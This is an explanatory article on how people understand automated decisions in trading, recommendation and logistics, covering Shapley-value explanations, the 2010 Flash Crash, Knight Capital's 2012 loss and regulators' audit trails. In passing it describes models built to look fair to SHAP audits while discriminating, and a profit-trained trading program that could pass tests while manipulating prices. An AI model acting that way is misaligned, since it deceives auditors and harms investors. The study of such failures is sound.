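# Human comprehension of automated decisions in high-speed trading, recommendation and logistics optimisation

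## What it means to understand an automated decision

Human comprehension of automated decisions is the extent to which people can work out why software acted as it did. It matters most where software acts faster, or more often, than anyone can check. Trading programs send and cancel orders within millionths of a second. Recommender systems select and order what billions of people see on social networks and video services, usually by predicting what each user will do with each item. In logistics, software sets stock levels and plans vehicle routes. Opacity means that a person cannot work out, for whatever reason, why a system made a decision. In all three fields, it affects the people who run the software as well as the public.

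When people ask why an automated system made a decision, they usually have an unstated alternative in mind. If a trading program sells 500 shares while the price is rising, a trader may want to know why it sold rather than waited. If a social network places a stranger's post above one from a close friend, the user may want to know why the friend's post did not come first. If a lorry drives past the customer nearest the depot and makes its first delivery twenty kilometres further on, a dispatcher may want to know why it did not stop on the way. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites Miller's 2019 overview of social-science research, which found that people explain an event by contrast with something that did not happen. An explanation that answers one contrast may be useless for another. For example,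 if the dispatcher is told that the distant customer has a large order, that is true of the route but does not explain why the lorry passed the nearer customer without stopping.

The software behind these decisions comes in several kinds. Some of it follows rules that a programmer wrote. In a learned model, the internal numbers, or weights, come from fitting data rather than from a programmer. The model's inputs are called features, measured quantities such as the number of shares on offer at the best price, or how often a user has watched a friend's videos to the end. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to find which actions raise a reward such as profit. An optimiser, the usual tool for routing lorries, searches for the lowest-cost plan that meets constraints such as drivers' hours, delivery windows and vehicle capacity. The designer of an optimiser may have written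 every rule in it and still be unable to say offhand why a lorry passed a customer, because the reason depends on how that plan compares with others, and fifteen stops can be visited in about 1.3 trillion different orders. Many real systems combine these kinds, for instance when an optimiser plans deliveries using a learned model's forecast of demand.

### Whose understanding, and of what

People who say they understand a system may mean that they understand a single decision, such as an order placed at a particular price at 14:32. They may mean the model's general behaviour, such as what a trading program tends to do when prices fall quickly, or which kinds of post a ranking favours. Or they may mean the joint behaviour of many systems, as when dozens of trading programs react to one another's orders.

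A person can know one of these without knowing the others. An engineer who can trace a particular order to the features that produced it may not know what the same model will do in conditions absent from its training data. A regulator could establish statistically that a ranking favours angry posts without being able to explain the placement of any particular one. Every firm in a market could understand its own program perfectly while nobody understood how the programs behave together, since no firm has the others' code.

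The explanation needed also depends on who is asking. A developer wants to know which part of the data or code to change. An operator, meaning a person who runs, monitors or can overrule the system (a trader, ranking engineer, planner or dispatcher), has the narrower and more urgent question of whether to override a particular output. A regulator normally arrives afterwards and wants to know whether the firm broke a rule and whether the same thing could happen again. A developer can spend a week on an explanation, but a trader whose program is selling into a falling market cannot wait that long, so an explanation that is possible in principle may still come too late for the person who could have acted on it.

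Official definitions of explainability reflect this split between audiences. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, reports that regulators share no common definition. American banking agencies define explainability as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, which is roughly the developer's concern. The OECD's principles concern whether people affected by an outcome can understand how it came about. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority refers to how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A model could meet one of these definitions and fail another. International guidance for insurance supervisors recommends more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders.

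*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, drew responses from 118 firms. Among those using AI or planning to, 46 per cent reported only a partial understanding of the AI they use and 34 per cent a complete one. This is weak evidence about trading in particular, because the firms assessed themselves and the sample includes insurers and retail banks. The survey attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from third parties, which made up a third of all uses. Suppliers may therefore have some of the knowledge that firms lack, in which case the obstacle is not the mathematics of the model.

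### Burrell's three forms of opacity

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity that earlier debate had often treated as one. The essay *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) explains them plainly and considers a remedy for each.

The first is intentional secrecy, in which the owner of a system knows how it works and keeps others from finding out. The main reasons owners give are that competitors could copy a published method and that people who knew the method could game it by feeding it whatever it rewards. Google has both reasons for guarding the details of its search ranking. Because people create this opacity, they can end it by changing the secrecy laws or giving independent auditors access.

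Burrell's second form of opacity is technical illiteracy. Even if every company published its source code, most people could not read it. The remedies are slow, such as teaching programming in schools and training specialist journalists.

The last is a mismatch between the mathematics of learned models, which work with very large numbers of features, and human reasoning. It affects developers too, and publishing code does not remove it. The code mostly specifies how to train the model and run it afterwards. The weights, which are learned from the data, determine why one post ranks above another. Burrell pointed to data sets with billions of examples, each with "thousands or tens of thousands of properties", and to rules that change during training. So a reader of a platform's ranking code, such as the code that X has published, can learn how the parts fit together and still not know why a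 given post came first.

Publishing the weights as well would help less than readers might hope, because they would get a very long list of numbers in which the effect of any one depends on many others. Even in a network of perhaps a hundred units that performs an easily understood task, recognising handwritten digits, a data scientist who inspects the weights can only guess that one unit responds to a vertical stroke.

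The essay also places under this heading the sprawling code that large teams patch together over many years and attach to other systems. This seems to be a different problem. A patient reader could follow even messy hand-written code from input to output and find reasons in a form that people use. Tracing every multiplication in a learned model is also possible, but it would give the reader the correct result without a reason for it.

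### A working test

Burrell's categories describe causes, but an investigator usually knows only that something has happened, that nobody has explained it, and that the company says the system is complicated. Her category of intentional secrecy is also too broad for this purpose, because it covers both a trading firm that keeps its strategy from rivals, which is ordinary business, and a firm that gives investigators a false account. The three-question test below borrows from her distinctions but is not her own.

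1. Could anyone give the explanation?
2. Has that person withheld or falsified it?
3. Would full disclosure let a competent reader answer the question?

If somebody could explain an automated decision but has not, it is a case of secrecy or deliberate concealment. Secrecy means keeping information from others, lawfully or not, without necessarily misleading them. Deliberate concealment means withholding or falsifying an explanation so that others stay ignorant or are misled. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what people knew, when they knew it, and what they told whom, because inspecting the software cannot settle the question.

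If nobody can give the explanation, the third question is whether the decision would still be opaque after full disclosure, when a competent reader has the code, the data and the trained model. Opacity that remains after that is inherent. Quite often it would not remain, and the explanation is missing because nobody has done the work to find it. For example, the dispatcher may not know why the lorry drove past the nearest customer, although nobody has hidden the reason and a person could understand it. Anyone with access to the optimiser could force the route to include that stop, run it again and compare the two costs.

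One has to apply the test to a single question at a time, because a ranking model might be inherently opaque about why one post came first but clear about whether it favours video over text. Several answers can also hold at once. If engineers had added a temporary bonus for live video by hand, they could explain that part of the stranger's high position, though they might be concealing it. The learned part of the score would still be opaque to everyone. If the company described only the learned part, its answer would be true but would omit the explanation it could have given.

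Missing records can also make a decision impossible to explain. A trading model's output depends on the inputs at that instant and on the version of the model then running. If the firm saved neither, even full disclosure of what it still has will not explain the output. This gap results from a decision about storage, which may have been innocent, rather than from the nature of the model.

### Shapley values, with a worked example

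Developers who cannot tell from a model's weights why it made a decision often use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the decision computed afterwards by a separate method. In the Bank of England survey, 81 per cent of firms using AI used some explainability method, and 64 per cent used one based on Shapley values. If such methods recovered the reasons for a decision, much of the opacity that looks inherent would disappear.

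The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it into a method called SHAP. They proposed treating an explanation as a model in its own right, simpler than the original, in which each feature receives a credit and the credits add up to the output. The players are the features and the winnings are the prediction. To find the credit for feature i, one adds the features one at a time, notes how much the output changes when i joins, and averages that change over every possible order of joining:

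φ(i) = (1/N!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here N is the number of features, the sum runs over all N! orders, S is the set of features that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S count. Under this rule, the credits add up exactly to the gap between the output and a baseline, two features that always contribute equally get equal credit, and a feature that never changes the output gets none.

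Suppose two models score posts for a feed. Feature A is present if the user follows the author, and feature B if the post is less than an hour old. Model 1 gives 10 points only if both are present. Model 2 gives 5 points for each feature present.

| Features present | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 5 |
| B only | 0 | 5 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |

A post with both features scores 10 in either model, and the baseline is a post with neither. In Model 1, whichever feature is added first contributes nothing and the second contributes 10, so each feature's average over the two orders is (0 + 10)/2 = 5. In Model 2, each feature adds 5 in either order. The explanation is therefore the same for both models, with A and B contributing 5 each.

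Without A, Model 1 gives 0 and Model 2 gives 5. Someone who took "A contributed 5" to mean that the score would fall by 5 without A would be right about Model 2 but badly wrong about Model 1, and nothing in the explanation distinguishes the two models.

The example depends on its baseline. SHAP normally measures from the model's average output over some set of data. If each feature is present in half of all posts, independently of the other, the credits become 3.75 each in Model 1 and 2.5 each in Model 2, so the two explanations are no longer the same. But the credits still do not predict the effect of removing A, which lowers the output by 10 in Model 1 and by 5 in Model 2.

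The problem extends beyond toy models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for methods, such as SHAP, whose credits sum to the gap between output and baseline and which treat each feature separately when features do not interact. Any reasonably rich class of models, including most neural networks, contains endless pairs that share the same credits but behave arbitrarily differently when one feature changes. A user who has only the credits cannot be sure of predicting that behaviour better than by random guessing. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that every SHAP chart is misleading, and the credits are informative for a model that is a plain weighted sum. However, the paper also reports failures on average in experiments on eight standard data sets.

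The number can also mislead about which features matter most. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the credit whatever its value, so with values of 1, 2 and 50, each receives a third of the output of 100. They also show that the credits depend on what counts as a feature. If the developer of Model 1 feeds in the age of the post twice, from two databases that always agree, A's credit rises from 5 to 6.67 under the version of the method that treats knowing one copy as knowing the other. The two copies share the remaining 3.33, though no post's score has changed.

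*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that Shapley values, even when calculated exactly, can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and none to a relevant one. A feature is relevant here if it appears in at least one rule that is enough to determine the prediction and contains no unnecessary conditions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. A decision maker who relies on these values can therefore look for the cause of a prediction in the wrong place.

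People seem to rely on explanations when judging whether a model is good enough, sometimes without understanding them. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for release. In fieldwork by Passi and Jackson, managers at one company declared a model useful because the highly weighted features matched their business intuition. Explanation tools could also be used for deliberate concealment. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on a protected characteristic when given realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that a common version of SHAP generates, so the resulting explanation made the models look fair.

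Shapley values are still useful. They explain why an output differs from the average one, and they can suggest where a developer should look first. But it is a mistake to treat the credit they assign to each input as the model's reasons, or as a forecast of what the model would do if something changed.

### Testing in place of explanation

Some people conclude that explanation is the wrong goal. They think a system should be judged by how it behaves under test, and that if it behaves well enough, nobody needs to know why. Trading firms have defended their algorithms this way, by pointing to the output. The results on attribution partly support this view. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with altered inputs, which they found can work better than more elaborate methods. In the example above, running each model once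 without A answers the question that the Shapley values could not.

In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, again cited by Kumar and colleagues, participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a sizeable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that regulators may have to accept complex models that perform better but have limited explainability, provided there are adequate safeguards. For capital requirements, their suggested safeguards include restricting such models to certain categories of risk and setting a minimum for the calculated requirement.

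The case for testing looks convincing for questions of the form "what would it do if…?", but it is weaker elsewhere. A test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try or that appear in past data, and the failures people most want explained tend to occur outside those conditions. Under the guidance for insurers that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe, a system that cannot give enough confidence in unexpected conditions should fail safely or pass the matter to a person. Testing how programs behave together is harder still. A firm can run its trading program against last year's prices, but those prices do not respond to the program's orders, and the firm cannot include its competitors' software in the test.

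Tests also measure only what the tester chose to measure. A program trained by reinforcement learning to raise profit would pass a profitability test even if it made the money by illegally manipulating prices. To catch that, someone has to suspect it and design a different test, and the suspicion usually starts from some idea of how the profit arises. An investor who lost money on a particular order, or a court deciding who should pay for the loss, wants to know about that order, and good average performance doesn't explain it.

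Testing a model requires access to it. A developer can query it a million times in a morning, but a regulator or an outside researcher can do so only if the owner allows it or the law requires it. If the owner supplies only its own test results, outsiders have to take the company's word for them, as they would with an explanation.

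## The 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital's 2012 loss

In two of the best-documented failures of automated trading in the United States, the people watching could not work out what was happening in time to stop it. On 6 May 2010, in what traders call the Flash Crash, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen. On 1 August 2012, a brokerage named Knight Capital accidentally bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares in 45 minutes. Both the sell program at the centre of the official account of the crash and Knight's faulty software followed rules that people had written by hand, rather than learned models.

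### The order book and the speed of trading

An exchange matches buyers with sellers through an order book, its live list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. Suppose the highest buy orders are for 300 contracts at 1,100.00 and 400 at 1,099.75. Someone who sends an order to sell 500 at whatever price is available will sell 300 at the first price and 200 at the second. The best remaining buy order is at 1,099.75, so the next seller gets a lower price. Traders call the quantity waiting near the current price the depth of the book. A sale of a given size can move the price much further when the book is thin than when it is deep.

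Prices can also fall because buyers leave. Much of the market's depth comes from firms that post buy and sell orders at the same time, hoping to earn the small gap between them, and their software can cancel those orders faster than a person would notice. A drop in price can also cause more selling by triggering stop orders, which are investors' instructions to an exchange or broker to sell if the price drops to a certain level.

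High-frequency traders, who profit by reacting within fractions of a second, race one another to trade against orders whose prices have just gone out of date. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured these races using London Stock Exchange message records, which include failed attempts to trade as well as successful ones. A large British share had about one race a minute, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal such as a light, which is at least 20,000 times as long.

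Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that on the day of the crash, orders on the Nasdaq exchange in New Jersey began to respond to price changes in Chicago after 7 or 8 thousandths of a second. Light would take just under 4 thousandths of a second to cover the distance. A human operator cannot approve individual orders at these speeds, and can only choose the program's settings beforehand and stop it afterwards.

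### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

Share prices had been sliding all day amid worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was a hedge against losses on shares the company already held.

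The official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the American futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reports that the program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. That rule spreads a large sale over several hours in a calm market but speeds it up when trading is frantic.

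The exchange's parent company, CME Group, published the E-mini's volume for each five-minute period of that half-hour. The last column below applies the 9 per cent rule to the average volume per minute in each period.

| New York time | Contracts traded | Selling rate under the rule, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 | 1,330 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 | 2,911 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 | 4,458 |
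| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 | 4,970 |

By this arithmetic, the program would have sold about 41,000 contracts by 2:45. The staffs put the actual figure at about 35,000, so the rule fits the program's behaviour fairly well. The selling rate more than tripled within 15 minutes, although nobody at the fund company had decided to sell faster as prices fell.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They do not usually hold large positions for long, and after accumulating about 3,300 contracts they began to sell too, selling about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. Few long-term investors were ready to buy then, so the fast traders increasingly traded with one another. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The staffs compared this to a game of hot potato. Volume counts a contract every time it changes hands,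 so this trading also raised the sell program's target. Under the program's rule, higher volume meant that the market could absorb more.

Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of CME Group, gave the US Senate a price-by-price account of the last second in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. At 2:45:27 the E-mini was trading just under 1,070, and several sellers took it down to 1,062. That price triggered a stop order for 150 contracts, which pushed the E-mini to 1,060.25. Further stop orders were then triggered and took it to 1,059. Another stop order for 150 contracts took it to 1,056, where there were still more stop orders. The price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts.

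CME's Stop Logic, an automatic safeguard, then stopped the sequence. It pauses trading if stop orders would move the price beyond a set distance, which for the E-mini was 6 points. During the pause people can enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange matches none of them. Trading stopped for five seconds and resumed at 1,056.75. Within three minutes the price had risen by 40 points.

Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell briefly from around $40 to one cent. Duffy blamed inconsistent rules, because when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share, orders went to other exchanges that had not slowed it and had fewer buyers. The CFTC and SEC staffs also found that many trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far. Employees then had to judge whether the prices were real or the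 result of faulty data, and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some firms withdrew from the market while they checked. This caution was sensible for each firm, but it further reduced the number of buyers when there were already too few.

### Why the findings took until 30 September

Investigators identified the large seller quickly. The two staffs published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash. According to *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, an article in the derivatives trade publication FOW, these findings already singled out one firm that had sold but not bought between 2:32 and 2:51. All E-mini trading takes place on a single exchange, which had the whole order book. Even so, some 250 firms and 9,000 user accounts had been active in that market during the hour, and Duffy's staff had more than 3 million messages to review.

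Shares were much harder to follow because the same share trades on many exchanges and also away from them, and no regulator had a single record of all the orders. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) says investigators instead used trading records requested from brokers through the "blue sheets" system, audit trails that covered only certain markets, and the exchanges' own data. To follow an order from a broker through several exchanges, staff had to convert these records to a common format and match them using shared fields, but some sources had no fields in common. The SEC calls the process cumbersome and prone to error.

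The full findings are dated 30 September, and the SEC (2010) released them the next day. In *Declawing The CAT*, a February 2025 statement, SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw complained that the agency had needed nearly five months to find the causes and still did not know who had been harmed.

Even perfect order records would have listed what each program did but not the rule that made it do so. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts have no access to the specifications of the programs trading that day, and nobody can rerun the day with one of them removed. The staffs could ask firms why their systems had stopped buying, but the answers depended on what each firm knew and was willing to tell.

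This makes the crash hard to classify under the three-question test. Waddell & Reed's rule could be stated in a sentence, and the other firms' rules were ordinary trade secrets. No one has ever had all the code, so it is unknown whether a competent reader could use it to explain the combined result. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the crash was inherently opaque.

### Disputed causes

CME rejected the emphasis on one seller, arguing that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running, and that the market had been falling well before the program began. The exchange had a commercial interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but its figures are right. However, the volume overstated how much selling the market could absorb, because a large part of it consisted of fast traders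 passing contracts to each other. The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, roughly ten times the most that the high-frequency traders were willing to hold between them, so other buyers had to take nearly all of them.

Kirilenko and co-authors examined trading records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. By their account, these traders did not start the crash but made it worse by quickly selling what they had just bought. A firm checking its own program during the crash could have correctly concluded that the program was behaving normally.

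Easley and co-authors put more weight on the hours before the sell program started. They argued that trading had become increasingly one-sided, and that firms posting both buy and sell orders, which tend to lose money in such conditions, eventually withdrew. If they are right, the fund company's sale hit a market that was already fragile, and another large order might have had the same effect.

Both studies relied on completed trades. Aldrich and colleagues argued that these were not enough, because orders that never result in a trade also affect what traders do. They rebuilt the E-mini order book message by message, to the millisecond and to a depth of ten price levels on each side. They compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when CME handled more messages than on any previous day. Message traffic during the crash was high, but no higher than on that day, when no comparable collapse occurred,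 so message volume alone is a poor explanation for the crash.

The reconstruction by Aldrich and colleagues broadly supports the official account of a nervous market combined with a badly designed sale. To test whether this was enough to cause a crash, they built a simulation with two high-frequency traders and a third trader representing everyone else. It could produce a flash crash without any news, and the risk depended on the ratio of high-frequency traders to long-term investors. The simulation shows only that the mechanism could work, and they acknowledge that other explanations might fit the same data.

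The cause of the recovery is less settled than the cause of the fall. Duffy credited the five-second pause, but Aldrich and colleagues found that for eight minutes after it, orders on Nasdaq stopped responding to price changes in Chicago, which they had followed closely all day. For about three of those minutes, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 traded well above the matching E-mini price. Traders would ordinarily have bought the cheaper one and sold the more expensive one until the gap closed. According to the paper, they most likely didn't because many had already reached the limits on how much they could hold.

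The same paper reports that, around the time the crash began, some trades in that fund started to appear late in the public feed of share trades, mixing old prices with new ones. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust the prices, or the reports may have been late because trading was so heavy. The paper treats the finding as preliminary and does not choose between these explanations.

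### The charges against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, American authorities brought civil and criminal charges against Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the complaint, his program typically placed 600 contracts for sale at each of four price levels some way above the best available price, and moved them with the market so that nobody would buy them. The authorities alleged that the resulting imbalance had helped to cause the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish that he had caused the crash.

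Aldrich and colleagues tested the causal claim directly, using data from 34 trading days between April 2010 and August 2011. They measured how an extra 2,400 contracts for sale, the usual size of Sarao's orders, related to the price change over the next five seconds. At the levels he used, the effect was at most 0.0135 of a basis point, where a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent. The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. A second model, which allowed orders, trades and prices to affect each other for about two minutes, also found only tiny effects. The statistical link weakened when they left out the day of the crash. They suggest that the apparent effect may arise only because his program was very active on a day when prices collapsed for other reasons.

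These results make Sarao an unlikely main cause. But they are averages over mostly ordinary days, and a false impression of heavy selling could matter more when traders are already frightened. The paper concedes that nobody can now rule out that some programs were looking for imbalances deep in the order book and stopped trading because of them. It also argues that even if the crash would not have happened without him, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

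The charges also complicate the story because they involve deliberate deception during an event that had looked like an accident. In May 2010, Duffy told the Senate that CME's review had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity, although the exchange already had Sarao's orders in its records. A cancelled order looks the same whether the trader changed his mind or never meant to trade, so telling the difference requires evidence of a pattern and of intent. Manipulation also comes up later in the cases of Jane Street in India and of simulated traders that learn to manipulate prices.

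### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's failure involved one faulty program at one firm, and nobody was hiding information from the firm's staff. In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its router, SMARS, took large "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

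The problem began with Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005, programmers moved that counter to an earlier part of the router's code. No one tested whether Power Peg still worked without it, presumably because no one expected to run the function again.

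In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new program for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or on-off marker, that had once activated Power Peg. An order with the flag on was now supposed to run the new code. From 27 July, technicians copied the new code onto the router's eight servers in stages, but they missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check their work.

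When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the fills, but that information did not reach the router. From 212 parent orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

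From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails before trading opened at 9:30. The e-mails referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC thought they gave Knight a chance to find the fault in time. They did, though a reader would also have had to know what Power Peg was, nine years after the firm had stopped using it.

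Senior staff noticed a problem at the opening, when they saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, so the person watching had to remember it. The screen also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

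The technology team then suspected the newest change to the router and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the flag switched on, and the flag now activated the old Power Peg code on those servers too, so they began to behave like the eighth. Going back to the previous version is a sensible first step for most software faults, but here it made the problem worse because nobody knew that the previous version contained a working switch for a broken function.

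After about 45 minutes, Knight had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. By July 2013 Knight had merged with another trading firm.

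Anyone with the code from all eight servers and enough time could explain every unwanted order, and the SEC order does so in a few paragraphs, so this is not inherent opacity under the three-question test. No one withheld the explanation from Knight's staff, who lacked it because it depended on scattered facts about a 2005 programming decision, one technician's omission and the contents of a folder of unread e-mails.

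They also did not need the explanation to stop the losses. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have shut the router down without anyone knowing about Power Peg. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading. The case supports the view that automatic limits can serve some of the purposes people expect of explanations, at least when a safe way to stop exists. Repairing a system still requires an explanation of the fault, as the seven servers showed.

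Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to generate real price quotes on the Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### What regulators can reconstruct now

The Flash Crash led the SEC to require a Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders in American shares and share options. The agency adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016, but the exchanges did not report the system fully working until July 2024. The trail is now regulators' only source of order-level information across all these markets. They can follow an order from the broker that received it through each exchange to its cancellation or execution, and put events on different exchanges into a single time sequence.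 If the trail had existed in May 2010, the staff investigating that month's share trading would have had much of the data they instead assembled by hand.

The audit trail would still not have shown regulators the whole event. It does not cover futures, so the E-mini orders from Waddell & Reed and Sarao would have been in CME's records. It also does not contain trading firms' code. In the Knight case, regulators would have been able to see within a day or so that one broker had sent a flood of orders, but the reason was in the code on Knight's servers. Similarly, regulators can see the orders of firms that now trade on learned price forecasts, but not the models that prompted them.

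The SEC has since cut the system back because of concerns about cost and privacy. In 2016 it expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the budget first approved for 2025 was more than $248 million, partly because trading had grown far beyond the SEC's estimates. The SEC also removed names, addresses and other personal details from the records. Crenshaw objected that the agency was "wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime". The change protects investors if someone steals the data, but regulators must now use other sources to identify who was behind an order.

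In March 2026 the SEC (2026) approved further savings by letting the exchanges delete data older than three years and stop linking the stages of an order's life in interim records unless a regulator asks. The charges against Sarao came almost five years after the Flash Crash, and Aldrich and colleagues published their reconstruction later still. In a similar dispute about share trading, the audit trail's data might be gone by then unless someone had preserved it.

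On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the audit trail and fund it with money from Congress. Twenty-nine exchanges and other self-regulating bodies now own it jointly, which the agency considers difficult to manage, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. Firms would report substantially the same information, and the current requirements stay in force while the SEC takes public comments.

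## Learned price forecasts inside trading firms

Waddell & Reed's sell program and Knight's router followed rules that people had written. Some of the fastest trading firms now use a learned model for one part of the decision, forecasting where a price will go next. In 2022 the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, asked a group of high-frequency trading firms it supervises what kinds of model their trading programs used. It published the results in 2023 in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*.

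### What the AFM found

AFM staff designed a questionnaire with help from several trading firms, then discussed the answers in interviews with the firms' specialists. The firms traded with their own money, mostly as market makers, which post buy and sell orders at the same time, or as arbitrage traders, which profit from small price differences between related products. The AFM warned that its sample does not represent high-frequency trading in general. It studied how each program reached a decision, but not how the programs interact in the market. It does not report examining any code, so its findings depend on what the firms told it.

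At these firms, 80 to 100 per cent of the programs that traded shares and futures had a learned component. Options traders relied less on learned models to set prices, but still used them widely to estimate quantities such as volatility, which is how much a price tends to move. The models ranged from regressions, which add up weighted features, to neural networks. Nearly all were trained by supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples paired with the right answer, in this case the state of the market at some moment and the price that followed.

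The models typically had between 100 and 1,000 features, and some had more. Most features described the order book and recent trading, and none came from analysis of what a company was worth. Many were versions of the same quantity. A model might include the balance of buy and sell orders over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds. The firms also updated the weights regularly, which could change how a program behaved even if the rest of its code stayed the same.

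Programmers still wrote the rules for when a program should send, change or cancel an order in response to a forecast. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, although most thought it might become a promising technique.

### Implicit and explicit use of a learned model

The AFM noticed that a firm might say no when asked whether it used machine learning in trading, but yes when asked whether its trading programs used any number that a learned model had produced. A learned model that forecasts a price does not itself trade. To avoid the confusion, the AFM distinguished between implicit and explicit use, and illustrated the difference with a very simple trading program. In slightly adapted form, it reads:

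```
if price_will_be_higher(share):
    send_buy_order(share)
```

Nothing in these two lines shows whether the program uses a learned model, because that depends on how the first line gets its answer. In one version, experienced traders choose a few signals and a threshold for each:

```
def price_will_be_higher(share):
    return trend_last_10_seconds(share) > 1%
```

In another version, the answer comes from a regression trained on 1,000 features:

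```
def price_will_be_higher(share):
    return trained_model(features(share)) == "up"
```

The AFM calls the second version implicit use. Both versions send orders by the same rule, but in the first a trader can explain a purchase in one sentence, by saying that the price had risen by more than 1 per cent in ten seconds. In the second, the reason is that a weighted combination of 1,000 numbers predicted a price rise.

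With explicit use, the learned model also chooses what to do:

```
state = current_market_state()
take_best_action(state)
```

The programmer supplies a list of possible actions but does not know in advance which one the program will take. Reinforcement learning is the main example. The AFM found that most of the firms often used implicit programs. This limits how much could go wrong, because a program that can only buy when it forecasts a rise cannot create a new kind of order. However, the learned model still determines the forecast, and therefore the timing and direction of every trade.

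The AFM's distinction also helps in interpreting a later survey by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports that 728 firms responded in the third quarter of 2025 and described 836 uses of AI, in operation or in development. Only ten of these were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. The sample probably explains most of the gap between these figures and the AFM's 80 to 100 per cent, since 63 per cent of respondents had fewer than 50 staff and only eight firms were Dutch. Some trading firms may also have left out a regression that supplies one number to a larger program, because they did not think of it as AI.

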